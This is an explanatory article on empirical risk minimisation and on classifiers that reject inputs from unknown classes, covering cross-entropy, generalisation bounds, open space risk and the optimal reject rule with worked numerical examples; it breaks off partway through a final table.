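# Empirical risk minimisation and classifiers that reject unknown classes

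## Training a classifier by minimising its average loss

Classification means assigning an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one class from a fixed list. In machine learning, a program learns to do this from examples labelled with the correct class. The usual training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is to choose, from a set of candidate functions, the one with the lowest average loss on these examples.

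ERM assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the training examples, which can fail to hold in use. A program that reads handwritten digits may be given a letter, and it will return a digit anyway. Researchers in two closely related fields, out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition, therefore add a second decision to the classifier, which is whether to accept the input or reject it as belonging to no class seen in training. The theory of ERM is much older than this work. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), it originated in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s along with the support vector machine, a type of classifier developed from it.

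### The setting

The known classes are the K classes with labelled training examples, numbered 1 to K. A classifier f is a function that assigns one of these K labels to every input x. The theory assumes that the training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) are independent draws from a joint probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), where y is the label of x. Inputs from P are in-distribution (ID). Inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), and here they come from the unknown classes.

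P is unknown, and the theory assumes that it stays fixed but nothing about its shape. Labels may be partly random, either because people make mistakes, as they do when marking emails as spam, or because classes overlap. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, if 60% of people 1.70 metres tall are men, any guess of sex at that height is wrong at least 40% of the time. The assumption that examples are drawn independently is more demanding. It is reasonable for digits from many different writers but fails in drug discovery, where chemists label only the few compounds they picked for testing.

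A loss ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on each answer. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of f is its expected loss under the true distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Under the 0-1 loss, the risk is just the error rate on future inputs. Computing it would require P. The training set gives an estimate, the empirical risk:

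R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

ERM takes a set F of candidate functions, for example all the settings of the weights in one neural network, and returns

f̂ = the f in F with the smallest R̂(f).

In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik calls this an induction principle. It replaces the expected loss, which cannot be computed, with the average loss on the training data. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it. Whether the replacement is sound depends on F, as explained below.

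### The best possible classifier

If P were known there would be nothing to learn. At each input x the best answer is the most probable label there, and the rule that always gives it is the Bayes classifier:

f_Bayes(x) = the k with the largest Pr(Y = k | X = x).

To see why it is optimal, look at a single input. The conditional error of a classifier f at x is the probability that f mislabels a known-class input located there:

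r(x) = Pr(Y ≠ f(x) | X = x) = 1 − Pr(Y = f(x) | X = x).

If three classes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at some x, a classifier that answers "1" there is wrong with probability r(x) = 0.3, and one that answers "2" is wrong with probability r(x) = 0.8. The risk is the average of r(x) over inputs, R(f) = E[r(X)], so a rule that makes r(x) as small as possible everywhere also has the smallest risk. No classifier can reduce r(x) below 1 − maxₖ Pr(Y = k | X = x).

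The same idea works for losses that weigh some mistakes more than others. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the conditional risk at x as Σₖ ℓ(f(x), k) Pr(Y = k | X = x), which reduces to r(x) under the 0-1 loss. Whichever loss is used, the class probabilities at x are enough to work out how likely f is to be wrong there.

### From counting errors to cross-entropy

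Minimising the 0-1 loss directly is impractical. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It doesn't work with the 0-1 loss because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Even for linear classifiers, finding the one with the fewest training errors is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

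The way round this is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the 0-1 loss during training. The standard choice for K classes starts from K real-valued scores z₁(x), …, z_K(x), called logits, which the network computes for each input. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x)).

The cross-entropy loss on an example (x, y) is −log p_y(x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. When the task requires a single class, f returns the one with the largest pₖ(x).

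Average cross-entropy also gives an upper bound on the error rate. If f mislabels x, some wrong class has at least as much probability as the true one, so p_y(x) is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. The error rate on any sample is therefore at most the average cross-entropy on that sample divided by log 2.

The more important property concerns what the minimiser estimates. Fix an input x, write qₖ for the true probability of class k there, and pₖ for the softmax output. The expected cross-entropy at x is

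−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ + Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ).

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when pₖ = qₖ for every k. So the function that minimises expected cross-entropy outputs the true class probabilities. The class with the largest output is the Bayes label, and that label's conditional error r(x) is 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x).

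Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) calls cross-entropy the canonical example. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that the property may not look obvious, because the loss on any single example depends only on the probability assigned to the true class. The other classes affect the average loss because inputs like x sometimes have other labels, and assigning more probability to one class leaves less for the rest.

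That result concerns the minimum over all possible functions, but training searches a restricted set, where the guarantee can fail. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give a counterexample with one-dimensional inputs and two equally common classes, one spread evenly over the interval from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of either class is exactly 1/2. Logistic regression, which is softmax with two classes and linear logits, can only fit a smoothly rising curve, so its outputs are badly miscalibrated. Among inputs to which it gives a probability of, say, 0.6, the share that belong to the class is not 0.6. Large networks are more flexible. Błasiok and colleagues observe that many recent ones are well calibrated, although an earlier generation of image classifiers was not. They also prove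 that a predictor is close to calibrated when no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its expected loss by much.

Vasilyev and colleagues tested how well softmax outputs predict a classifier's errors on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They took a weak network with an average loss of 1.30 and predicted its loss on each input. Using the softmax outputs of a stronger network gave a mean absolute error of 0.28. The weak network's own outputs gave 0.96, and the best of three models trained to predict the loss directly gave 1.09. Temperature scaling, a standard correction to softmax outputs, raised the stronger network's figure from 0.28 to 1.71. Softmax outputs therefore carry information about r(x), but it would be rash to treat them as exact probabilities.

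### Why a low training error says something about the true error

Take one classifier f and fix it before seeing any data. On each training example it either errs or does not, so under the 0-1 loss R̂(f) is an average of n independent zeros and ones whose mean is R(f). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray:

Pr(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

ERM breaks the condition because it uses the data to choose f. In a counterexample from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with label −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 up. A classifier that memorises the training points and answers +1 everywhere else has an empirical risk of zero, the lowest possible, so ERM may return it. This classifier is wrong on half of new inputs, the same as guessing. ERM therefore does not guarantee good performance on new inputs if F contains every function.

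Now suppose that F contains only M functions. Each has its own small chance of an unlucky sample, one on which its training error is off by more than ε. The union bound says that the probability of at least one such accident is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities:

Pr(some f in F has |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2M exp(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side to δ, the probability of failure that one will tolerate, and solve for n. This gives the finite-class bound, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states for two classes. The argument is the same for K, since all it uses is whether f errs:

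n ≥ (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2M / δ).

For M = 1,000,000 candidate functions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, ln(2M/δ) is ln(40,000,000), or about 17.5. Dividing by 2ε² = 0.005 gives n ≥ 3,501. With 3,501 examples, there is 95% confidence that the training error of every one of the million functions is within 0.05 of its true error.

The promise about the function that ERM selects follows in three steps. Let f_best be the candidate in F with the lowest true risk. Then

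R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + 0.05 ≤ R̂(f_best) + 0.05 ≤ R(f_best) + 0.1.

The first and last steps apply the bound, once to each function, and the middle step holds because f̂ was chosen to have the lowest empirical risk. So the excess risk, the amount by which the risk of f̂ exceeds that of the best candidate, is at most 0.1.

The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. A single fixed function would need 738 examples for the same accuracy, so choosing among a million takes less than five times as much data, and choosing among a billion would take only 4,883 examples. Halving ε to 0.025 has a larger effect, quadrupling the requirement for a million candidates to about 14,000. The bound shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, when some candidate makes no errors under P. If ERM then returns a function with no training errors, Zhao shows that its true risk is at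 most (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n. For a million candidates and an error of 0.05, that takes only 337 examples.

The bound on the gap holds for any way of choosing from F, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states explicitly, so the bound of 0.05 also applies to a candidate chosen for its low cross-entropy. The limit of 0.1 on the excess risk does not apply to such a candidate, because it requires choosing the candidate with the fewest training errors.

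### Infinite classes and large networks

A network with real-valued weights represents infinitely many functions, so M is useless as a count. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces it, in the two-class case, by counting the labellings that F can produce on a finite set of points. F shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2ᵐ ways to label them, some function in F produces that labelling. The VC dimension h is the size of the largest set that F can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can shatter three points but no set of four, and linear rules in d dimensions have h = d + 1. The number of parameters is an unreliable guide: the functions sign(sin(ax)), with the single parameter a, have infinite VC dimension. When h is finite, the number of labellings on n points grows only polynomially once n exceeds h, and a version of the union-bound argument goes through. Vapnik gives the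 result that, with probability 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

R(f) < R̂(f) + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln δ) / n].

For linear rules in ten dimensions and 10,000 examples, the added margin is about 0.1.

For large networks the margin is too wide to be useful. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result of Bartlett and colleagues that the VC dimension of a deep network grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers. A network may have ten million weights and 50,000 training images. Once h reaches n, the margin exceeds 1, so it places no limit on the error rate. A better constant would not solve this problem. Zhao describes experiments in which Zhang and colleagues gave real images random labels, and networks trained in the ordinary way still fitted them almost perfectly. Such a network can only perform at chance on new images, yet it comes from the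 same F as one that generalises well, so a useful bound has to depend on more than F.

Bounds computed from measurements of the trained network are tighter. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound the error by the sum of three measured rates. They retrain the network without part of the data, then measure on that part how often a nearest-neighbour vote in the retrained network's last hidden layer gets the label wrong, and how often the vote differs from that network's prediction. On separate unlabelled inputs, they measure how often the retrained network disagrees with the original. With a statistical margin added for each rate, the sum certifies an error of at most 12.4% for one network on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. The second figure is loose, but Göring and colleagues know of no earlier non-vacuous bound on CIFAR-100.

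In practice most people keep a test set aside. The network is chosen independently of the test examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with M = 1. With ten thousand test images, the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error rate at 95% confidence, however many weights the network has.

### What the risk leaves out

Every quantity so far is an average over P, which produces only inputs of known classes. In *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) call this the closed-world assumption, meaning that the classes in use are the same as those in training. The risk does not constrain f in regions where P has zero probability.

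For example, suppose known-class inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, with class 1 below 0.5 and class 2 above. One classifier assigns everything above 0.5 to class 2 and everything else to class 1. Another assigns only the numbers between 0.5 and 1 to class 2 and everything else to class 1. Both have zero risk, and they cannot be told apart with any amount of data from P. If an input from an unknown class has x = 5, the first classifier assigns it to class 2 and the second to class 1. Both are wrong because the input belongs to neither class.

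The softmax outputs may not indicate any uncertainty either. Suppose that the logit for class 2 exceeds the logit for class 1 by 10(x − 0.5), a reasonable fit to the data. At x = 0.6, close to the boundary, class 2 gets a probability of 0.73. At x = 5, far from anything in the training set, it gets a probability within 10⁻¹⁹ of 1. Real networks can fail in the same way. Tao and colleagues note that models trained by ERM are known to give overconfident predictions on OOD inputs.

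The K softmax outputs sum to 1 for every input, so f cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The outputs estimate the probability of each known class, given that the input belongs to one of them. Adding an output K + 1 for "unknown" does not help by itself, because no training example has that label and cross-entropy falls as the extra probability shrinks towards zero. Rejecting unknown classes requires a separate function, the detector g, and a risk that includes g's errors.

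## Writing down the task with a detector

A classifier in use receives inputs of known classes mixed with inputs of unknown ones. Write P_in for the distribution of the known-class inputs, P_out for that of the unknown-class inputs, and π for the unknown share, the fraction of inputs that belong to unknown classes. Each input then comes from the mixture

(1 − π)·P_in + π·P_out.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use this formula for the distribution of test inputs. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, uses it for the unlabelled inputs that a system collects after deployment. The labelled training examples still come from P_in alone. Most of the difficulty of the subject arises because whoever builds the system therefore starts out knowing neither π nor P_out.

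The unknown share counts inputs, not classes. A program that reads handwritten digits could meet thousands of other symbols, yet see one of them only once in ten thousand inputs. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, who gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, count classes instead. Their "openness" is

1 − √(2·N_train / (N_test + N_target)),

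where the three numbers count the classes used in training, the classes that appear in testing and the classes that the system should recognise. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, point out that this can go below zero. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 test classes it comes to about −0.05. They put N_train in place of N_target, which gives 0.11 for the same case. Neither version depends on how often the unknown classes turn up, so openness cannot stand in for π.

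### The pair and the combined output

The system now has two functions, the classifier f and a detector g, which gives 1 for "accept as known" and 0 for "reject as unknown". Together they produce one output:

h(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and h(x) = K + 1 if g(x) = 0.

The extra label K + 1 covers all unknown classes, because the task does not require telling them apart. Fang and colleagues build h from a K-class classifier and a two-class detector.

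Conversely, any function h with K + 1 possible outputs can be split into f and g. Let g reject exactly the inputs where h(x) = K + 1, and let f copy h on the inputs that g accepts and give any known label to the rest. Combining f and g returns h, so the pair and the single (K+1)-class function describe the same decisions. The labels that f gives to rejected inputs never reach the user, so two pairs that differ only in those labels are the same system.

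Keeping the functions separate lets one add a detector to a working classifier later without changing the classifier. It also makes it easy to see that ERM is hindered by the lack of a sample from P_out, not by the number of candidates. A million candidates for f and a thousand for g give at most a billion combinations, and by the finite-class bound, 4,883 labelled examples are enough for that many. But those examples would have to come from the test mixture, with unknown-class inputs included and labelled as such.

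### Five outcomes

An input is either known or unknown, g either accepts or rejects it, and f is either right or wrong. That leaves five distinct outcomes, because f's answer is irrelevant after a rejection and cannot be right for an unknown class.

| Input | g | f | Outcome | Cost in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | accepts | right label | known, labelled correctly | 0 |
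| Known class | accepts | wrong label | known, mislabelled | 1 |
| Known class | rejects | not used | known, rejected | 0.3 |
| Unknown class | rejects | not used | unknown, rejected | 0 |
| Unknown class | accepts | every label is wrong | unknown, labelled | 1 |

In Du's example of the last row, a model trained on driving scenes confidently labels a helicopter as one of its known classes.

Two numbers summarise what g does. The known-acceptance rate is the share of known-class inputs that g accepts, and the unknown-acceptance rate is the share of unknown-class inputs that g accepts. A good detector has a high known-acceptance rate and a low unknown-acceptance rate. Accepting everything makes both rates 1 and rejecting everything makes both 0, so neither means much without the other. Neither rate depends on π, because each is a share within one group.

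### An example small enough to work by hand

Suppose every input falls into one of four cells, A, B, C and D. The table gives the probability of each cell under P_in and P_out, and the conditional error r of f in that cell.

| Cell | p_in | p_out | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Cell A holds typical known inputs, which f labels almost perfectly. Cell B is similar, except that a fair number of unknown inputs look like known ones and also fall there. In cell C, the known classes resemble each other and f is wrong nearly half the time. Most unknown inputs fall in cell D, where known inputs are rare.

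The unknown share π is 0.2. A wrong label has a loss of 1, whether the input was known or unknown. Rejecting a known input has a loss of 0.3, which might represent the cost of having a person look at it. Rejecting an unknown input has a loss of 0, since that is the correct answer.

Without a detector, the risk on known inputs is the average of r under P_in:

0.45 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0965.

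This is the closed-set risk, the only one that ordinary training and testing would report. In use, 80% of inputs are known and cost 0.0965 on average, and the other 20% are unknown and cost 1 each:

0.8 × 0.0965 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2772.

The true cost per input is almost three times the reported one, and 72% of it comes from the unknown classes.

### Two risks and a weight

The same calculation works for any pair. Let ℓ(h(x), y) be the cost of the output h(x) when the true label is y, with y = K + 1 for every unknown class. Fang and colleagues define one risk for each group of inputs:

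R_in = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], with (X, Y) from the known classes,

R_out = E[ℓ(h(X), K + 1)], with X from P_out.

R_in covers both possible mistakes on a known input, mislabelling it and rejecting it. If every mistake has a loss of 1, R_out is the unknown-acceptance rate. Fang and colleagues allow any loss that is zero for correct answers and positive for others, although one of their theorems assumes that the loss for rejecting a known input is at least as large as the loss for mislabelling it. The example gives rejection the smaller loss, because a person can sort out a rejected input while a wrong label may go unnoticed.

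The weighted risk combines the two:

R_α = (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out.

Setting α = π gives the expected loss per input in use. α has its own symbol because π is usually unknown, and the choice of detector can depend on its value. In the example, accepting everything gives R_in = 0.0965 and R_out = 1, while rejecting everything gives R_in = 0.3 and R_out = 0. Rejecting everything has the lower weighted risk at α = 0.2 (0.24 against 0.2772), but accepting everything has the lower weighted risk at α = 0.1 (0.187 against 0.27).

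One can guess π from experience, or choose α to reflect how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Fang and colleagues define a stricter condition, "strong learnability", which requires a training procedure whose output comes close to the lowest achievable R_α for every α between 0 and 1 at once, as the number of training examples grows. With such a procedure, not knowing π would not matter. The condition is demanding because the same h would have to be nearly the best choice both where unknowns are rare and where they are common.

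### The detection error and the training objective

Many papers evaluate g without reference to f. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, use the detection error

L(g) = ½·(share of known inputs rejected + share of unknown inputs accepted).

This amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are unknown and that the detector's two kinds of error are equally bad. If g rejects only cell D in the example, the known-acceptance rate is 0.95 and the unknown-acceptance rate is 0.30, so L = ½ × (0.05 + 0.30) = 0.175. If g also rejects C, the rates fall to 0.80 and 0.20, and L rises to 0.20.

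For training, Tao and colleagues minimise a sum with one term for each function:

R_closed(f) + α·R_open(g).

R_closed is the ordinary classification risk on known inputs. R_open is the error of the detector g on known and unknown inputs, which training replaces with a cross-entropy loss that uses artificial unknowns. Here α multiplies all of g's error, including its rejections of known inputs, whereas the α in the weighted risk of Fang and colleagues multiplies only the losses on unknown inputs.

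The three quantities are closely related when every mistake costs 1. A known input then counts towards R_in if f mislabels it or g rejects it. Adding the two shares counts some inputs twice, namely those that f would mislabel and g rejects. Call the share of such inputs m. Then

R_in = R_closed(f) + (share of known inputs rejected) − m.

Adding R_out, the share of unknown inputs accepted, to both sides gives

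R_in + R_out = R_closed(f) + 2·L(g) − m.

The sum R_closed(f) + 2·L(g) is never too low, and it is exact when g rejects no known input that f would have mislabelled. Leaving out the term m can still change which detector ranks higher. Here m is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 when g rejects only D, but 0.07 when g rejects both C and D, because f mislabels many known inputs in C.

| Cells rejected | L(g) | R_closed + 2·L(g) | R_in + R_out |
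|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.175 | 0.4465 | 0.4440 |
| C and D | 0.200 | 0.4965 | 0.4265 |

The detection error and the two-term sum are both lower when g rejects only D, but the actual risk of the pair is lower when g rejects C as well. Rejecting C loses fewer correct labels than it appears to, because f would have mislabelled many of the inputs there. An objective that scores f and g separately cannot account for this.

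### Which class is "positive"

Papers differ in what they call positive, so anyone comparing their formulas has to check this first. Tao et al. and Du treat known inputs as positive, so their true positive rate (TPR) is the share of known inputs accepted and their false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unknown inputs accepted. In a paper that treats unknown inputs as positive, TPR is the share of unknown inputs rejected and FPR is the share of known inputs rejected. Scheirer et al. use "positive" for the single class that the system is looking for, and their negatives include other classes that have training examples.

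The codes also vary. Chen and colleagues use 1 for known and 0 for unknown, while Fang and colleagues use 1 and 2 in their two-class detector. For the extra label, Fang and colleagues use K + 1, and Bendale and Boult use 0 in *Towards Open World Recognition*.

Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Fang, Tao and their colleagues use scores that are higher for inputs more likely to be known, so the detector accepts inputs that score above the threshold. The unknownness score s(x) has the opposite sign, so a higher value favours rejection, and g rejects when s(x) exceeds λ. Multiplying both the score and the threshold by −1 converts one convention into the other. If a detector appears to do much worse than guessing, the only error may be the sign of its score.

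### A risk that does without P_out

All the risks above that count mistakes on unknown inputs need P_out, or at least a sample from it. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a penalty that needs neither. They reason that we know where the training examples lie, and that far from them we have no good basis for giving any known label. They call this distant region open space, and the penalty measures how much of it the system labels as known.

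Bendale and Boult make the region precise. Draw a ball of radius ρ around every training example, and a very large ball S that contains all of them. Open space O is the part of S outside the small balls. With a single class to recognise, accepting an input is the same as labelling it, so the open space risk depends only on g:

R_O(g) = ∫_O g(x) dx / ∫_S g(x) dx.

The numerator is the volume of open space that g accepts, and the denominator is the total volume that g accepts. Suppose training inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1, with ρ = 0.1 and S running from −9.5 to 10.5. A detector that accepts everything above 0 accepts a length of 10.5, of which 9.4 is open space, so its open space risk is 0.90. A detector that accepts only 0 to 1.2 has an open space risk of 0.1/1.2, or 0.08.

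Scheirer and colleagues justify using volume by the principle of indifference, under which alternatives should get equal probability when there is no reason to prefer any of them. They need the large ball because no probability distribution can be uniform over an infinite space.

Low open space risk is easy to achieve on its own by accepting almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore balance it against the empirical risk R_E on the training examples, and define open-set recognition as the problem of minimising

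R_O + c·R_E,

where the constant c sets the balance. With a very large c, only training errors matter, and a linear classifier may accept everything on one side of a plane, however far away. With c close to zero, the detector shrinks to the immediate surroundings of the training examples and rejects many new inputs of the known class. Bendale and Boult prove that certain scores that decrease with distance from the training data always have a threshold with zero open space risk, but they add that a detector may generalise barely or not at all at that threshold.

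The first method built on this objective, the 1-vs-set machine of Scheirer and colleagues, adds a second plane parallel to that of a linear support vector machine and accepts only points in the slab between them. They calculate that the half-space behind a single plane has an open space risk close to 1 when the large ball is much bigger than the region of the training data. They give the slab a risk of zero because its share of the ball's volume shrinks to zero as the ball grows. But here they divide by the volume of the ball, whereas the formula above divides by the volume that g accepts. Under that formula, the slab's risk also approaches 1 in two or more dimensions, because a slab extends to infinity along the planes. Dividing by the volume of the ball in effect gives the unknown-acceptance rate for unknowns spread evenly over the ball, so the slab's advantage depends on an assumption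 about P_out.

A more general objection is that volume depends on how one represents the inputs. Suppose the input is a length, the training examples run from 1 to 10 cm, and g accepts everything from 1 to 100 cm. If we ignore the small margin ρ, 90 of the 99 accepted centimetres are open space, so the risk is 0.91. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 1 to 10 is as long as the range from 10 to 100, so the risk is 0.50, even though the detector makes the same decisions. An image has no obviously correct scale either, since one can measure volume in pixel values or in the features of any layer of a network.

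Scheirer and colleagues partly concede this. They call their formula "only one theoretical possibility" and say that other definitions could include losses, class densities and class frequencies, but would require more assumptions about unknown classes. Geng and colleagues likewise regard the formula as a qualitative description, but say it guided a series of later algorithms.

Bendale and Boult prove that if a detector limits open space risk after a linear change of representation, such as a projection onto fewer dimensions, it also limits the risk in the original space, up to a constant factor. But if the risk in the transformed space is not zero, the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions dropped. The theorem does not cover the features of a deep network, which are not linear functions of the pixels.

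A change of scale preserves the distinction between accepting no open space and accepting some, provided that the same inputs still count as open space. This distinction supports the modest design rule that a detector should accept only a bounded region around the training data, but it does not give a number to compare with R_in or multiply by a cost. Open space risk also leaves out unknown inputs that resemble known ones. If D is the open space in the four-cell example, a detector that rejects D has zero open space risk but still accepts 30% of unknown inputs.

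### Deciding what counts as unknown

The user has to decide what P_out covers. A classifier trained only on photographs of ten kinds of animal may receive a photograph of an eleventh, which is plainly an unknown class. It may also receive a pencil drawing of one of the ten, such as a dog.

Du, like Fang and colleagues, defines unknown inputs by their class, so the drawing is known. Chen and colleagues do the same, and add that changing an input without changing its meaning leaves it in-distribution. But they had in mind changes too small to notice, and a drawing differs much more from a photograph. Tao and colleagues instead call an input OOD if the density of P_in there is below some level, which they typically set so that 5% of known inputs fall below it. The drawing is OOD by that definition, and so are the most unusual 5% of ordinary dog photographs. An eleventh animal that looks very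 much like one of the ten could count as in-distribution.

The outcome table suggests counting drawings of known classes as known inputs with their own conditional error, because f may still label them correctly and the user may still want its answer. For a new class, by contrast, every label that f can give is wrong. With the losses from the example, rejecting 1,000 drawings gives a total loss of 300. Accepting them gives a loss of 150 if f labels 85% correctly. If f labels only half correctly, the loss from accepting them is 500, and g should reject them because of f's error rate, even though their classes are known. The photographs in the training set give no reliable estimate of that error rate, so someone has to label a sample of drawings to measure it.

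Other cases depend on the purpose of the system. In an example from Scheirer and colleagues, a biologist is interested in a single species of fish, so the system should reject every other species, including those with training examples. Geng and colleagues put classes that have no training examples but do have a description, such as a list of attributes, in a separate category. A system that can use the description may be able to name such a class. If it can, rejecting the class would be a mistake.

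It is best to settle these questions before collecting test data. If the user wants drawings of dogs to be classified as dogs, but the drawings are labelled "unknown" in the test set, a system that classifies them as dogs will have a worse unknown-acceptance rate.

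## Which inputs the best rule rejects

If P_in, P_out, π and the class probabilities were all known, finding the best pair would only require comparing two costs at each input, with no training. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives this rule for a general set of costs. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) arrives at the same rule in different notation.

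### Comparing the two costs

The costs are those in the outcome table, with three of them now written as symbols. A wrong label on a known input costs 1. Rejecting a known input costs c_RK, labelling an unknown one costs c_LU, and rejecting an unknown one costs c_RU. In the four-cell example, c_RK, c_LU and c_RU are 0.3, 1 and 0.

As with the Bayes classifier, the best pair takes the cheaper option at each x separately. Known inputs arrive at x with density (1 − π)·p_in(x) and unknown inputs with density π·p_out(x), so the two options contribute

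accept: (1 − π)·p_in(x)·r(x) + π·p_out(x)·c_LU,

reject: (1 − π)·p_in(x)·c_RK + π·p_out(x)·c_RU.

The choice of label affects only r(x), so the best f is still the Bayes classifier. This assumes that every label is equally bad for an unknown input. If a mushroom identification app is given a species with no training examples, "edible" is a much worse answer than "poisonous", so the best label would depend on how likely the input is to be unknown.

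Rejecting is better when the first line exceeds the second. Moving the unknown terms to one side and dividing by (1 − π)·p_in(x) gives the optimal detector, which rejects x when

r(x) + (c_LU − c_RU) · π/(1 − π) · w(x) > c_RK.

Here w(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) is the likelihood ratio, which Franc and colleagues write as g(x). The left-hand side is the unknownness score s(x), and the threshold λ is the loss for rejecting a known input. Where p_in(x) is zero but p_out(x) is not, the ratio is infinite and the detector rejects x, provided that the loss for labelling an unknown input is greater than the loss for rejecting it.

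The factor π/(1 − π)·w(x) is the odds that an input at x is unknown. In the example, known inputs in cell D make up 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 of all inputs and unknown inputs in D make up 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14, so the odds are 3.5 to 1. With the example's costs, the score is the probability that f would mislabel a known input at x plus the odds that an input at x is unknown.

The derivation of g does not require f to be the Bayes classifier. The same rule gives the best detector to put in front of any fixed classifier, however poor, as long as r(x) is that classifier's own conditional error.

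If every mistake costs 1, the rule takes a familiar form. It rejects when r(x) plus the odds exceeds 1, which is the same as

π·p_out(x) > (1 − π)·p_in(x)·(1 − r(x)).

The left-hand side is the density of unknown inputs at x, and the right-hand side is the density of inputs at x for which f's label is correct. The system therefore answers "unknown" exactly when "unknown" is more probable than the most probable known label. This is the ordinary Bayes classifier for K + 1 classes. This is also why rejecting C lowered R_in + R_out in the earlier comparison of detectors. That sum weighs known and unknown inputs equally, as if π were 0.5, and the score of C is then 0.45 + 0.67 = 1.12, just above the threshold of 1.

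### Chow's rule

With no unknown inputs, π is zero, the second term disappears, and g rejects when

r(x) > c_RK.

This is Chow's rule. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace it to a 1970 paper by Chow, which proposed a fixed penalty for declining to answer. Since r(x) is 1 minus the probability of the best label, a penalty of 0.3 means accepting an input only if its best label has a probability of at least 0.7. With two classes, the best label always has a probability of at least 1/2, so the rule never rejects an input when the penalty is 0.5 or more.

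Chow's rule rejects inputs whose class is hard to tell, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. It has no term for how unusual an input is. Narasimhan and colleagues give an extreme example, in which all known classes are equally probable at every x. The conditional error is then the same everywhere, so Chow's rule either accepts every input or rejects every input, regardless of which ones come from unknown classes.

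### The likelihood-ratio test

If f makes no mistakes on known inputs, or if the user gives those mistakes no weight, only detection matters, and the rule rejects when w(x) exceeds a constant. This is the likelihood-ratio test. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other detector with the same known-acceptance rate has a lower unknown-acceptance rate.

A cell's ratio w is the share of unknown inputs that fall in it divided by the share of known inputs that do. It is 0.04 in A, 0.51 in B, 0.67 in C and 14 in D. A detector that must accept a certain share of known inputs lets in the fewest unknown ones by accepting the cells with the lowest ratios first. If it has to accept 95% of known inputs, it can accept A, B and C, which lets in 30% of unknown inputs. Any other way of reaching 95% lets in at least as many.

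The test gives only the best trade-off between the two acceptance rates. Like the detection error, it does not take into account whether f would have labelled the rejected known inputs correctly.

### The four cells

With π = 0.2, the odds factor π/(1 − π) is 0.25. The next table gives each cell's score and how much the cell adds to the total risk under each decision.

| Cell | r | w | Score r + 0.25·w | Cost if accepted | Cost if rejected |
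|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0112 | 0.1080 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.0500 | 0.0840 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.0740 | 0.0360 |
| D | 0.05 | 14 | 3.55 | 0.1420 | 0.0120 |

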